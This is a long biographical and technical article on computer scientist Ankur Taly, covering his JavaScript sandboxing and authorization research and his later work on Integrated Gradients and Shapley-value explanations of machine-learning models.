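# Ankur Taly: from JavaScript security at Stanford to explainability research at Google

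## Security research at Stanford and Google, 2007–2016

Ankur Taly is a computer scientist who has worked on web software security and, since about 2016, on explaining the behaviour of machine-learning models. He holds a bachelor's degree from IIT Bombay and a doctorate from Stanford University, according to O'Reilly's conference biography *Ankur Taly* (2019). His thesis dates from 2013. He worked at Google until 2019, led data science at the startup Fiddler Labs in 2019 and 2020, and then returned to Google. His later work is in explainable AI, a field that develops methods for explaining why a machine-learning model produced a given output. One family of these methods, feature attribution, divides the model's output score among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question. Taly is best known as a co-author of Integrated Gradients, an attribution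 method from 2017.

Taly's first papers were about proving properties of programs and machines. The earliest on his page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a 2007 paper on static analysis (working out facts about a program without running it). It is followed by several on synthesizing the rules a controller uses to switch between modes.

### Untrusted code in a web page

Taly's doctoral adviser was John Mitchell, with whom he later taught. They studied the security risks of web pages that run JavaScript written by someone else, as pages with advertisements, maps or small applications ("widgets") usually do. Browsers separate sites by frame, but a script loaded from elsewhere gets the privileges of the frame it is loaded into, whatever server it came from, as Mitchell (2011) explained in *Web Security and Untrusted JavaScript*. An advertisement next to a login form can therefore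 read the password and send it to a remote server, or record every key the user presses. Taly's thesis, *Sandboxing untrusted JavaScript* (2013), adds that advertising networks can hide the source of the code behind several intermediaries, so the site's owner may not know whom to distrust.

The obvious remedy is to put foreign code in its own iframe. Mitchell says in his lecture that this slows the page, limits interaction between the page and the code, and rules out floating advertisements, which are more profitable. Facebook also wanted some applications to work inside a user's profile.

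Facebook and Yahoo both cleaned the code and put it directly into the page. Facebook's language for applications, FBJS, looked like JavaScript without the dangerous parts. Facebook's servers rejected `eval`, which runs a string as code, and added a prefix to each application's variable names, so that `document` became something like `a12345_document`. They also replaced risky expressions with calls to checking functions. Yahoo's stricter system for advertisements, ADsafe, banned the keyword `this` and required advertisers to access the page through a library object. Neither system came with a precise specification or a guarantee, and according to the thesis, even their security goals were unclear.

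### What every JavaScript program does

The thesis starts by stating two goals. The first is that no program admitted by the sandbox touches, when it runs, any name on the site owner's blacklist of sensitive property names. The second is that two untrusted programs from different sources share no global variables, apart from a fixed set of built-in ones.

Proving something about every program is hard because it requires an exact account of what any program does. The JavaScript language standard, ECMA-262, describes this in English. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly (2008), in *An Operational Semantics for JavaScript*, turned that description into an operational semantics, a set of mathematical rules that specify step by step how any program runs. Sergio Maffeis, of Imperial College London, was Taly's other main collaborator in these years. In their semantics, the state of a program at each step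 is a triple of the memory, the current scope (the object that holds the local variables) and the code still to run. Each rule turns one triple into the next. The full set of rules is about 70 pages long.

The three followed the standard clause by clause and ran test programs in several browsers to check their reading. One test defines a function `g` four times inside another function, twice in the branches of an `if`, and then calls it. Under the standard, the call should return 4. It did in Firefox, but it returned 1 in Safari and 2 in Internet Explorer's engine. A sandbox designed by testing in only one browser may therefore rely on behavior specific to that browser.

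The thesis calls this the first formal semantics of the entire standards-compliant language, which is fair with some qualifications. The 2008 paper omits the `switch` statement, the ordinary `for` loop, regular-expression matching, the date and mathematics libraries and the parsing of program text, on the grounds that formalizing them is laborious and adds little insight. It also omits the objects that scripts use to manipulate web pages, which belong to another standard. The proofs were done by hand.

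Two theorems came with the rules. The first is that a well-formed program can always take another step until it reaches a value or an exception. The second is, in effect, that a program's behaviour depends only on the part of memory it can reach by following references from its current scope and code. This matters for security because it turns the question of whether an advertisement can touch a given object into a question about paths in a graph.

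The group also used the rules to compile short, complete lists of dangers. A program can name a property in only three ways, `x`, `e.x` and `e1[e2]`. It can turn strings into code only through `eval` and `Function`. It can reach the global object, which gives access to everything else on the page, only through `this` and four built-in methods. Another list contained the names that JavaScript looks up without the programmer writing them, such as `toString` when it converts an object to text.

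In the mailing-list thread *Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript*, Hopwood (2009) pointed out that one entry in the hand-made list, `toNumber`, appears nowhere in the standard, and asked whether it was "a figment of the authors' imagination". The extra name does not affect the proof, which only requires that the blacklist avoid the names on this list, but a missing name would have been serious.

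### Filters, rewriting and wrappers

Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly presented the first safe subset in *Language-based isolation of untrusted JavaScript* (2009). One version relied on filtering alone and was provably safe, but it was too restrictive to replace FBJS. Later that year, they combined three mechanisms in *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers* to recover most of the missing expressiveness.

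The first mechanism, a filter, inspects code before it runs and rejects it if it contains `eval`, `Function`, `constructor`, any blacklisted name, or any name that begins with a dollar sign, a prefix the sandbox reserves for its own variables. Filtering cannot deal with `e1[e2]`, because the program computes the property name as it runs. A script can join "toS" and "tring" to get `toString` without containing that name. The second mechanism therefore rewrites the expression to `e1[IDX(e2)]`, where `IDX` checks the computed name and substitutes the harmless name "bad" if the real one is forbidden. It also replaces `this` with an expression that yields `null` whenever `this` would be the global object. The third mechanism leaves the untrusted code unchanged and replaces the four built-in methods that can return the global object with wrappers that call the original method but withhold the global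 object.

FBJS had nearly the same parts, but its `IDX` differed from the proven one in a way that left a security hole. Facebook's version converted the value of `e2` to a string to compare it with the blacklist. If the value passed, JavaScript converted it to a string again to fetch the property. An attacker could supply an object whose `toString` function returned "good" on the first call and a forbidden name on the second.

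Facebook's check tried to block this trick by rejecting any value that `instanceof` recognised as an object. But `instanceof` looks at an object's prototype, the object from which it inherits, so it misses objects that have none, as was the case for scope objects in Safari. The group obtained a scope object, gave it a `toString` method whose result changed, and used it to reach `constructor`. On a function, that property gives access to `Function`, which can run any string as code.

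Testing could easily miss this. An ordinary value converts to the same string both times, and an ordinary object fails the `instanceof` test, as it should. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Opera had a few objects that got past the test, but FBJS kept applications from reaching them. A tester would have needed the right browser, a kind of object that programmers rarely handle, and a conversion with a side effect. The group looked at the conversion, which the formal rules list as a separate step that can run arbitrary code.

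Facebook responded within hours by adding a check on `this` for Safari. Maffeis and colleagues thought the repair incomplete, since another browser might have other objects without a prototype. Their own `IDX` gives JavaScript a new object whose `toString` converts the attacker's value once, checks the result and returns that same result, without trying to recognise objects. This was the second such exchange between the group and Facebook in a few months. In November 2008 the group had found a way to overwrite Facebook's function for checking `this`, and Facebook had responded by renaming the function. In his 2009 slides, *Language Based isolation of Untrusted JavaScript*, Taly concluded that "temporary fixes to the currently known attacks" are not enough.

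The filters paper ends with a theorem that covers both goals for every program in the subset. As an exception to the second goal, two applications may still use the same built-in properties, which the paper assumes is safe.

### Object capabilities

A year later the same three authors showed that in FBJS it was not. Every JavaScript object inherits one shared `toString` function, and programs can attach properties to it because functions are objects. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly (2010) had one Facebook application store a message as a new property of `toString` and another application read it there. This let two cooperating applications communicate without Facebook's knowledge. Worse, one application could change built-in functions that Facebook's own library relied on. The group replaced the `apply` method of the built-in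 `bind`, which let them intercept a call inside the library and obtain a reference to the browser window.

Protecting the page from its applications does not protect the applications from each other, so Taly and his coauthors turned to object capabilities. In this model, a reference to an object is also the permission to use it. Code can get a reference only by receiving one or creating a new object. If two applications start with references to separate sets of objects, neither can interfere with the other. Operating systems had used the idea for decades, and Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) had brought it to web pages in the specification of Caja, Google's JavaScript sandbox.

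The model had no link to the exact rules of a programming language. The 2010 paper connects them through a weaker property called authority safety, which has two conditions. Code can gain access to something only through access that already exists. And when one piece of code interacts with another, its authority can grow only by what it receives in the exchange and what it creates itself. The authors proved that capability safety implies authority safety, and that authority safety is enough for isolation. They also proved that a subset of JavaScript based on Caja's core language is capability safe, and that a more expressive subset is authority safe without being built on capabilities. The second subset resembles their 2009 language, but its built-in objects are read-only, which closes the gap in the earlier theorem.

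The paper's results are limited because it models a page as a series of components that run one after another and covers only Caja's core language, not the translation from the friendlier language programmers would use.

The exercise also revealed three holes in ADsafe, which its designer, Douglas Crockford, promptly fixed. One was the same double-conversion flaw. ADsafe's function for creating page elements refused to create a script, but it accepted an object that converted first to "div" and then to "script". The same mistake appeared in two unrelated products, which suggests that it came more from a pitfall in JavaScript than from carelessness at Facebook.

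### Checking an interface automatically

To be useful, a sandbox must give untrusted code some functions to call, an API. These functions handle the objects that the sandbox protects, so a mistake in them can defeat the sandbox. *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a page that lets untrusted code add entries to a log but must prevent it from reading them. The page keeps the log in a private array and offers two functions: `push(x)`, which appends x to the array, and `store(i, x)`, which puts x at position i. Neither function returns the array. But an attacker can call `store` with "push" as the position and their own function as the value, which overwrites the array's `push` method. The next call to the API's `push` then runs the attacker's function with the array as its `this`, so the attacker can read the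 log.

To find such combinations by machine, the authors needed a more predictable language. TC39, the JavaScript standards committee, had taken a step in that direction in December 2009, when the fifth edition of the standard added a "strict mode" in which a program's text determines which variable each name refers to.

Secure ECMAScript (SES) restricts strict mode further. The authors worked with a closely related language they called SES-light, which freezes the built-in objects so that nobody can tamper with them and requires every call to `eval` to list the outside variables that the new code may use.

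Their tool, ENCAP, translates the API's code into facts in Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from old ones until nothing new appears. Further facts and rules represent the attacker and cover every possible call of every API function. If no derived fact shows that an attacker's variable could point to a protected object, the API is safe. The analysis ignores the order of statements and treats all calls of the same function as one, which keeps it fast but can cause false alarms. The authors proved from the rules of SES-light that ENCAP never passes an API that leaks a protected object.

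ENCAP found a hole in ADsafe through which untrusted code could reach the page's `document` object. People had studied ADsafe for several years by then, and other researchers had already run an automated analysis on it. After the hole was repaired, ENCAP proved that ADsafe kept its objects confined. The proof concerns direct references to protected objects in SES-light, a language that no browser implemented at the time. A page had to enforce SES-light itself, with a start-up script and a checker for all later code.

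The thesis describes SES as a proposal before TC39. Since then, SES has been developed mostly outside Google. According to *Google Caja*, a former team member's account of the project, the work continued under the names Secure ECMAScript and Hardened JavaScript, with funding from Agoric, a company that uses it to run blockchain contracts securely. *JavaScript Security*, a personal page on wal.sh with code dated October 2026, describes a function called `lockdown()` that still freezes built-in objects.

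### Macaroons and connected devices

Three of Taly's four co-authors on the 2011 paper, Úlfar Erlingsson, Mark Miller and Jasvir Nagra, worked at Google, and Taly moved there in about 2012. His publications show only that he moved between 2011, when he was still listed at Stanford, and 2014, when his first paper on Google's authorization work appeared.

That paper was *Macaroons* (2014), which Taly wrote with Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and others. A macaroon is a token that lets its holder use an online service, much like a browser cookie, but the holder can restrict what it permits before passing it on. It relies on a keyed hash, a function that computes a short tag from a key and a message. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key, and the tag does not reveal the key.

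Take a photo service with a secret key K, and write H(key, message) for the keyed hash.

1. The service issues Alice a token for album 17. It consists of the text "album 17" and the tag T0 = H(K, "album 17").
2. Alice wants a print shop to see the album without changing it. She adds the line "read only", computes T1 = H(T0, "read only"), and sends the shop both lines of text with T1. She keeps T0 to herself.
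3. The shop passes the job to a courier for the day. It adds "until 6 p.m.", computes T2 = H(T1, "until 6 p.m."), and sends the three lines with T2.

When the courier presents the token, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with T2. It then checks that the request is a read and the time is before six. The courier cannot drop the time limit, because a token without it needs the tag T1, which nobody can compute from T2. Dropping "read only" would require T0, which Alice never shared. Adding a restriction requires only one hash and can be done without contacting the service.

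Credentials more flexible than cookies already existed, but according to the abstract of *Macaroons*, they had not caught on because they were too complicated, too slow or too hard to introduce gradually. Like object capabilities, macaroons give authority to whoever holds them, and a holder can pass on less authority than it has. One co-author, Mark Lentczner, had earlier led a Google project for sharing capabilities through the browser.

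Taly then worked on devices that cannot count on a connection to a central server. *Distributed Authorization in Vanadium* (Taly and Shankar, 2016) presents an authorization model for devices that should be able to communicate securely without the internet, such as two phones side by side or a phone and a sensor. The model combines macaroons with SPKI/SDSI, an older scheme for delegating rights with public keys.

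Such devices must also find each other, but a device that announces itself to everyone nearby may reveal what it is and who owns it. Private discovery lets only authorized peers recognise the announcement. Taly worked on private discovery with David Wu, Asim Shankar and Dan Boneh, a reader of Taly's thesis. Their paper, *Privacy, Discovery, and Authentication for the Internet of Things*, won an outstanding paper award at the security conference ESORICS in 2016.

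## Integrated Gradients and its early uses, 2016–2019

In November 2016, Taly published a paper on neural networks with his Google colleagues Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan. A neural network computes its output from numerical weights set during training, and reading those weights rarely reveals why the network gave a particular answer.

Taly's colleagues Sundararajan and Yan had both written Stanford theses on auction theory. Sundararajan and Taly had shared an adviser, John Mitchell. The speaker's note to Sundararajan's student talk *Trade-offs in Cost-sharing* lists Mitchell and Tim Roughgarden as his advisers, and auctions and the design of secure systems as his interests. The talk was about auctions for a shared service, such as a network, whose cost depends on who joins. No such auction can recover its cost, give bidders no reason to lie and also create the most value for the participants,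 so Sundararajan looked for a way to measure the conflict between these goals. His 2009 thesis has the same title, according to Roughgarden's page *Current PhD Students*. Yan finished under Roughgarden in 2012 with a thesis, *Prior-independence*, on simple auctions that earn close to the best possible revenue without advance knowledge of how much bidders tend to value the goods.

In a 2017 post for the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, the three wrote that they were motivated "primarily" by intellectual curiosity. They also expected the work to help developers find faults and doctors check a diagnosis.

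### Why gradients mislead

In a linear model, each input's contribution is its coefficient times its value. The nearest equivalent to a coefficient in a neural network is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Researchers were already using gradients to mark the important pixels in a photograph.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, showed that gradients can fail to identify the pixels that support a network's label. They used Inception, a 22-layer Google network that scores 1,000 kinds of object. It labeled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with high gradients were to the left of or above the camera. When they blacked out those areas and ran the network again, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the highlighted pixels had not been supporting the label.

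The gradient can be close to zero even for the pixels that matter most, because the network's score saturates. Taly and his coauthors raised the brightness of thirty photographs from black to normal while recording the score. Every curve flattened before the end, most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. At normal brightness, the score has already levelled off, so small changes to the pixels barely affect it. In the blog post, the network gives a photograph of a fireboat a score of 0.999961, but the gradients multiplied by the pixel values add up to only 0.000046.

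### The method

The gradients are informative earlier on the curve, while the score is still rising. Integrated Gradients therefore adds them up along the whole way from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Write F for the network's score, x for the input and b for the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution to the i-th feature as

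IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from the baseline to the input.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates the difference between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the change in x raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the plain gradient gives x no credit. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2.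 Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Taly and his coauthors found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation system needed up to 1,000. The method works without changing the network, whereas rival methods required programmers to write special rules for passing scores back through each kind of layer. The code published with the blog post was fewer than 70 lines, including the code for drawing the pictures.

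The method also works on text, where the inputs are lists of numbers that represent words. In an example from the 2016 paper, a language model takes the input "the shareholders claimed more" and gives the next word, "than", a probability of 0.5307. Integrated Gradients assigns 0.6609 to "more", 0.1890 to "claimed" and negative amounts to the other two words, for a total of 0.5322. By contrast, the plain gradient for "more" is slightly negative.

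### Axioms instead of tests

The 2016 paper also compared Integrated Gradients with plain gradients in two tests. In the first, Taly and his coauthors blacked out the top-ranked 10% of pixels in 150 images, and the score fell further when the ranking came from Integrated Gradients. The second test used 100 images in which people had drawn boxes around the object. In 82 of them, a larger share of the attribution fell inside the box with Integrated Gradients than with plain gradients.

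They had limited trust in both results. A photograph with thousands of black pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the score may drop for that reason alone. The box test assumes that the network should use only the object's pixels, but a leaf may be good evidence for a butterfly. If a heatmap (a picture that colours each pixel by its attribution) highlights something odd, either the network or the attribution method may be at fault, and they could not think of an experiment to tell which.

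In their 2017 paper, Taly and his two coauthors listed properties, or axioms, that any reasonable attribution method should have, then looked for a method that has them. This approach suited Taly, whose thesis had relied on proofs where testing could miss an attack, but the axioms came from economics. The paper lists all three as equal contributors.

Sensitivity requires that a feature receive nonzero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the network's outputs for them differ. The one-variable example shows that plain gradients violate this. Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two of the leading methods at the time, violate it. They replace gradients with differences between two points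 and pass these back layer by layer. The chain rule makes the result for gradients independent of the intermediate steps, but it does not hold for such differences. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(b), and it implies sensitivity.

Economists had studied the same problem under the name of cost sharing. Several customers use a common facility whose cost depends on how much each of them demands, and that cost must be divided among them. If the cost function replaces the network and zero demand replaces the baseline, Integrated Gradients is the Aumann–Shapley method, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this. Sundararajan had already worked on the connection in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), written with Sun. The 2017 work newly applied the method to deep networks and argued that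 other methods failed there.

The argument that integrated gradients is the right method also rests on cost-sharing theory. Many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and adding up gradients along any of them gives a complete attribution. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" cites a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman as showing that only such path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two other axioms. One is linearity, meaning that attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions. The other is that a feature gets zero attribution if the output does not depend on it. The paper then proves that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features alike, where two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output.

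If attributions may be averaged over several paths, the Shapley value from game theory is an alternative to the straight line used by Integrated Gradients. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Taly and his coauthors compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1.

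On the straight line, the point is always (α, 3α), so x₁ is the smaller of the two and alone determines the output. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x₁ the full 1 and x₂ nothing. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change. In each order, the minimum stays at 0 until the second input changes, so that input gets all the credit, and the average is 1/2 each. Both answers are defensible, because x₁ limits the output but the output could not have risen without both inputs. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" calls the preference "somewhat subjective". Its practical objection to the Shapley value was the computation it required, since a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

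Sun and Sundararajan had already shown that the two rules agree only if the function is the sum of two parts, one that is linear in each variable when the others are held fixed and one that is a sum of functions of one variable each. For example, both rules give each variable 1.5 for the product x₁x₂ when the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The minimum function does not have this form, and neither do deep networks in general.

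The uniqueness argument was weaker than it looked in 2017. Averages of path methods, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy Friedman's axioms, so the theorem does not single out individual paths. The blog post mentions this in a parenthesis. A more serious problem is that the theorem comes from cost sharing, where a larger demand never lowers the cost, whereas a brighter pixel can easily lower a network's score. Daniel Lundstrom and two co-authors pointed out in 2022 that theorems about cost-sharing functions do not automatically apply to neural networks. They restored the result by adding an axiom that if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input, no feature may receive a negative attribution. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) continued this work. The method did not change, and its completeness and implementation invariance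 were never in doubt.

### What the early uses found

Some of the most convincing results came from using Integrated Gradients to find faults in networks. One network predicted whether a molecule would act on a given biological target. In one molecule, five carbon atoms with different neighbours received exactly the same attribution, 0.0043. Taly and his colleagues traced this to the network's design, which had too few layers to combine information about an atom with information about its surroundings. The network still predicted well, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. Another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, used the name "charles" as a cue for a yes-or-no question.

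Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, made such searches systematic. They studied three existing question-answering networks without retraining them. One answered questions about photographs and was right 61.1% of the time on the standard test. It correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" With an empty question as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". The network still answered "very" when the researchers changed words with low attributions, asking how spherical the bricks were or how fast the bricks were speaking.

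They then deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. But it kept 44.3% with no question at all, from the picture alone. Replacing the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "copyrights" gave a stronger result. The network's answer stayed the same 75.6% of the time on questions it had originally answered correctly.

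For the main attack, Taly and his coauthors began each question with a content-free phrase built from words that usually received high attribution. "In not many words" cut accuracy to 32.5%, and two similar phrases had about the same effect. With all three attacks combined, accuracy fell to 19%. To check whether unfamiliar phrases would lower accuracy whatever words they contained, they also tried three made of words with low attribution, such as "tell me". Those lowered combined accuracy only to 46.9%.

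The second network, Neural Programmer, answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, much like a database query. Four phrases, placed before or after the question, reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while control phrases reduced it only to 27.1%. It also got some answers right by luck, as when it answered "which nation earned the most gold medals?" by picking the first row of a table that happened to be sorted by medals. Its accuracy was 23% on a set of altered tables that included reordered rows.

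The third network answered questions about a paragraph. Other researchers had already tried to fool it by adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph, and 508 of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Attempts failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with high attribution, and 40% of the time otherwise.

The control phrases also provide some of the experimental support for the method that the 2017 paper lacked. They show that changing words with high attribution hurts the networks' performance more than changing words with low attribution.

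The 2017 paper applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and the attributions fell on visible lesions. In 2019, Rory Sayres, Taly and others published a follow-up study in *Ophthalmology*. Ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina by themselves, with the network's predicted grades, or with those grades and a heatmap. The predicted grades made them more accurate. Adding the heatmap also helped for patients who had the disease, but for patients who didn't, the doctors were less accurate than with no assistance. A likely reason is that a heatmap highlights some part of every picture, even when there is no lesion, so it can mislead a doctor even if it is faithful to the network.

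Taly's O'Reilly biography mentions this work together with a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In that paper, Kevin McCloskey, Taly and others (2019) used attributions to show that neural networks could accurately predict whether molecules bind to a protein without having learned the rule for binding.

### The dispute over random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) directly challenged Integrated Gradients from within Google. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A random network has learned nothing, so an explanation of its output should look quite different. For several methods, including Integrated Gradients, the heatmaps still looked similar and ranked the pixels in a similar order, as measured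 by rank correlation.

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) blamed two choices in the analysis. The first concerned black pixels. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always receives an attribution of zero, because the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. Nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is black, and so was the baseline. The attributions for any two networks are therefore both zero over most of the image, which pushes their correlation close to 1. The second choice was to drop the signs of the attributions, which made pixels that counted for the label look the same as pixels that counted against it.

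With only the non-black pixels included, the correlation fell to about 0.4. It went no lower because both maps still contain the image as a factor. Multiplying digits by purely random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. The authors added that this experiment did not show the method to be untrustworthy, but that they had not shown it to be trustworthy either.

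They were right to object to dropping signs, but their own recipe for pictures, on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, also adds up absolute values.

In their longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reported the correlation with and without the attributions' signs, and confirmed that with signs it drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. Their concern about the heatmaps was still valid, because the outline of a photographed bird remained visible after they had randomized many layers. They warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a real explanation. Guided backpropagation and a variant of it did worse, as their heatmaps hardly changed.

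By then the two sides agreed on the numbers for Integrated Gradients. The remaining question was about human readers, and Sundararajan and Taly had already conceded that it needed more work. Later research also cast doubt on the test. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the test's results depend on the images used, and guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for this.

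### Baselines and the limits of attribution

In practice, the same zero factor means that with a black baseline, the black parts of a camera can never receive credit, however much they contribute to the label. Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. More than one baseline fits that description, since random noise contains no objects either, and each gives different attributions. Sundararajan later worked on a version called Blur Integrated Gradients. According to its abstract on Google Research's page *Mukund Sundararajan*, it changes the image without accidentally creating new features.

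The authors had acknowledged other limits from the start. Attributions describe one input at a time and do not show how features combine. If a molecule binds only when two groups of atoms are both present, each group gets a number, but the numbers do not show that both groups are required.

Blair Bilodeau and others proved a more general limit in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. For sufficiently rich classes of models, such attributions can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature. The one-variable example above gives an idea of why. At x = 2, Integrated Gradients assigns x an attribution of 1, but moving x a little in either direction doesn't change the output. The attribution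 measures the change in output over the whole path from the baseline, so a user who reads it as a prediction about a small change in x will be wrong.

Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend testing the model directly, by changing the input and observing the output. Mudrakarta and colleagues had done this in 2018, using attributions to decide which words to change and then measuring the effect. The theorem does not rule out using the method this way, to suggest which changes to test.

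### Later use

Integrated Gradients is now a standard tool. The official tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, recommends it for finding model errors and skewed data, and Meta's Captum library provides it for PyTorch. In the talk *Analyzing deep neural networks using attribution*, Sundararajan (2022) gave the example of a model for detecting cancer in X-rays that relied on marks made by radiologists.

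Researchers also extended the method from a network's inputs to its internal parts. Conductance, which Sundararajan worked on, measures how much of the attribution flows through a given hidden unit. Research on circuits, the small groups of components in a language model that carry out a particular task, uses a related idea. To find a circuit, researchers replace the signal on one internal connection with the signal from a different prompt and see whether the answer changes. A large model has too many connections to test one by one, so they estimate the effect from gradients, which can vanish here as they can for inputs. In 2024, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov proposed averaging the gradients along a path between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does. Their technique was among the stronger ones in a 2025 benchmark of circuit-finding methods by Aaron Mueller and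 others.

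## Leading data science at Fiddler Labs, 2019–2020

By September 2019, Taly had left Google and was head of data science at Fiddler Labs, a Californian startup that sold companies software for explaining and monitoring their machine-learning models. Krishna Gade, who had led engineering teams at Facebook, Pinterest, Twitter and Microsoft, co-founded the company in 2018 "to make AI explainable", according to Fiddler's *The Key Role of Explainable AI in the Next Decade*. According to his O'Reilly biography, Taly's job was to develop Fiddler's core explanation technology, turn it into a product and promote it.

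Integrated Gradients could not explain every model that such customers used. It needs a model whose output changes smoothly, but decision trees sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, so their output changes in jumps. The Shapley value works with any model. Taly and his coauthors had set it aside in 2017 largely because of the computation it required for images, but a loan application requires less computation because it has far fewer features than a photograph has pixels.

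### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In a March 2020 Fiddler post, Taly explained it as a way to set bonuses. Alice, Bob and Carol join a company one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in profit when they join. That credit depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages each person's credit over all six orders in which the three could join.

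For M players, with v(S) for the payoff that a group S earns by itself, player i receives

φᵢ = (1/M) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(M − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of size |S| that the other players can form. The formula therefore averages what i adds to groups of each size, then averages those results across all sizes.

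The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: completeness, linearity, equal credit for symmetric players, and no credit for a player who never adds anything. These correspond to the axioms used to justify Integrated Gradients.

To explain a prediction, the method treats the features as players and the model's score as the payoff. An exact calculation with n features takes up to 2ⁿ runs of the model, so most programs instead sample some of the orders in which features can be added. A more basic difficulty is defining what it means for a feature to be absent. A sentence can omit a word, but a loan model always needs a number for the applicant's income.

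### One hiring decision, four explanations

Existing methods fill in an absent feature by drawing values for it from some distribution and averaging the model's scores. In *The Explanation Game* (2019), Taly and his Fiddler colleague Luke Merrick showed how much the result depends on that distribution. The methods they compared included SHAP, by then the most popular of them, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee had introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

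Their example is a moving company that screens applicants by whether they are male and whether they lift well. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. One model hires every man, and a second hires only men who lift well. Both give a score of 1 to a man who lifts well, and four methods explain that score as follows.

| Method | Source of values for an absent feature | Men-only model: male / lifting | Strong-men model: male / lifting |
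|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Applicants who share the features that are present | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.028 / 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | All applicants | 0.10 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.45 |
| QII | All applicants, each feature drawn separately | 0.10 / 0 | 0.075 / 0.475 |
| IME | Every possible value, equally likely | 0.50 / 0 | 0.375 / 0.375 |

SHAP's result for the men-only model is the most troubling. The average score is 0.9, because nine in ten applicants are men. Learning that the applicant is male raises the expected score to 1, and so does learning only that the applicant lifts well, because every good lifter in the data is a man. SHAP credits the full 0.1 increase to whichever fact comes first, so sex and lifting each get 0.05 on average, even though the model hires purely by sex.

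KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed as a way to approximate SHAP, avoids this by drawing the missing value for sex from all applicants, whether or not they lift well. But it must then run the model on women who lift well, and the data contain none. Fiddler's unsigned post *Causality in Model Explanations and in the Real World* acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to handle such unrealistic cases, but favours running the model on them. If a lender's model secretly uses only zip codes, an explanation based on observed data may attribute its decisions to income, which is correlated with zip code. Changing one feature while holding the other fixed shows which of the two the model uses.

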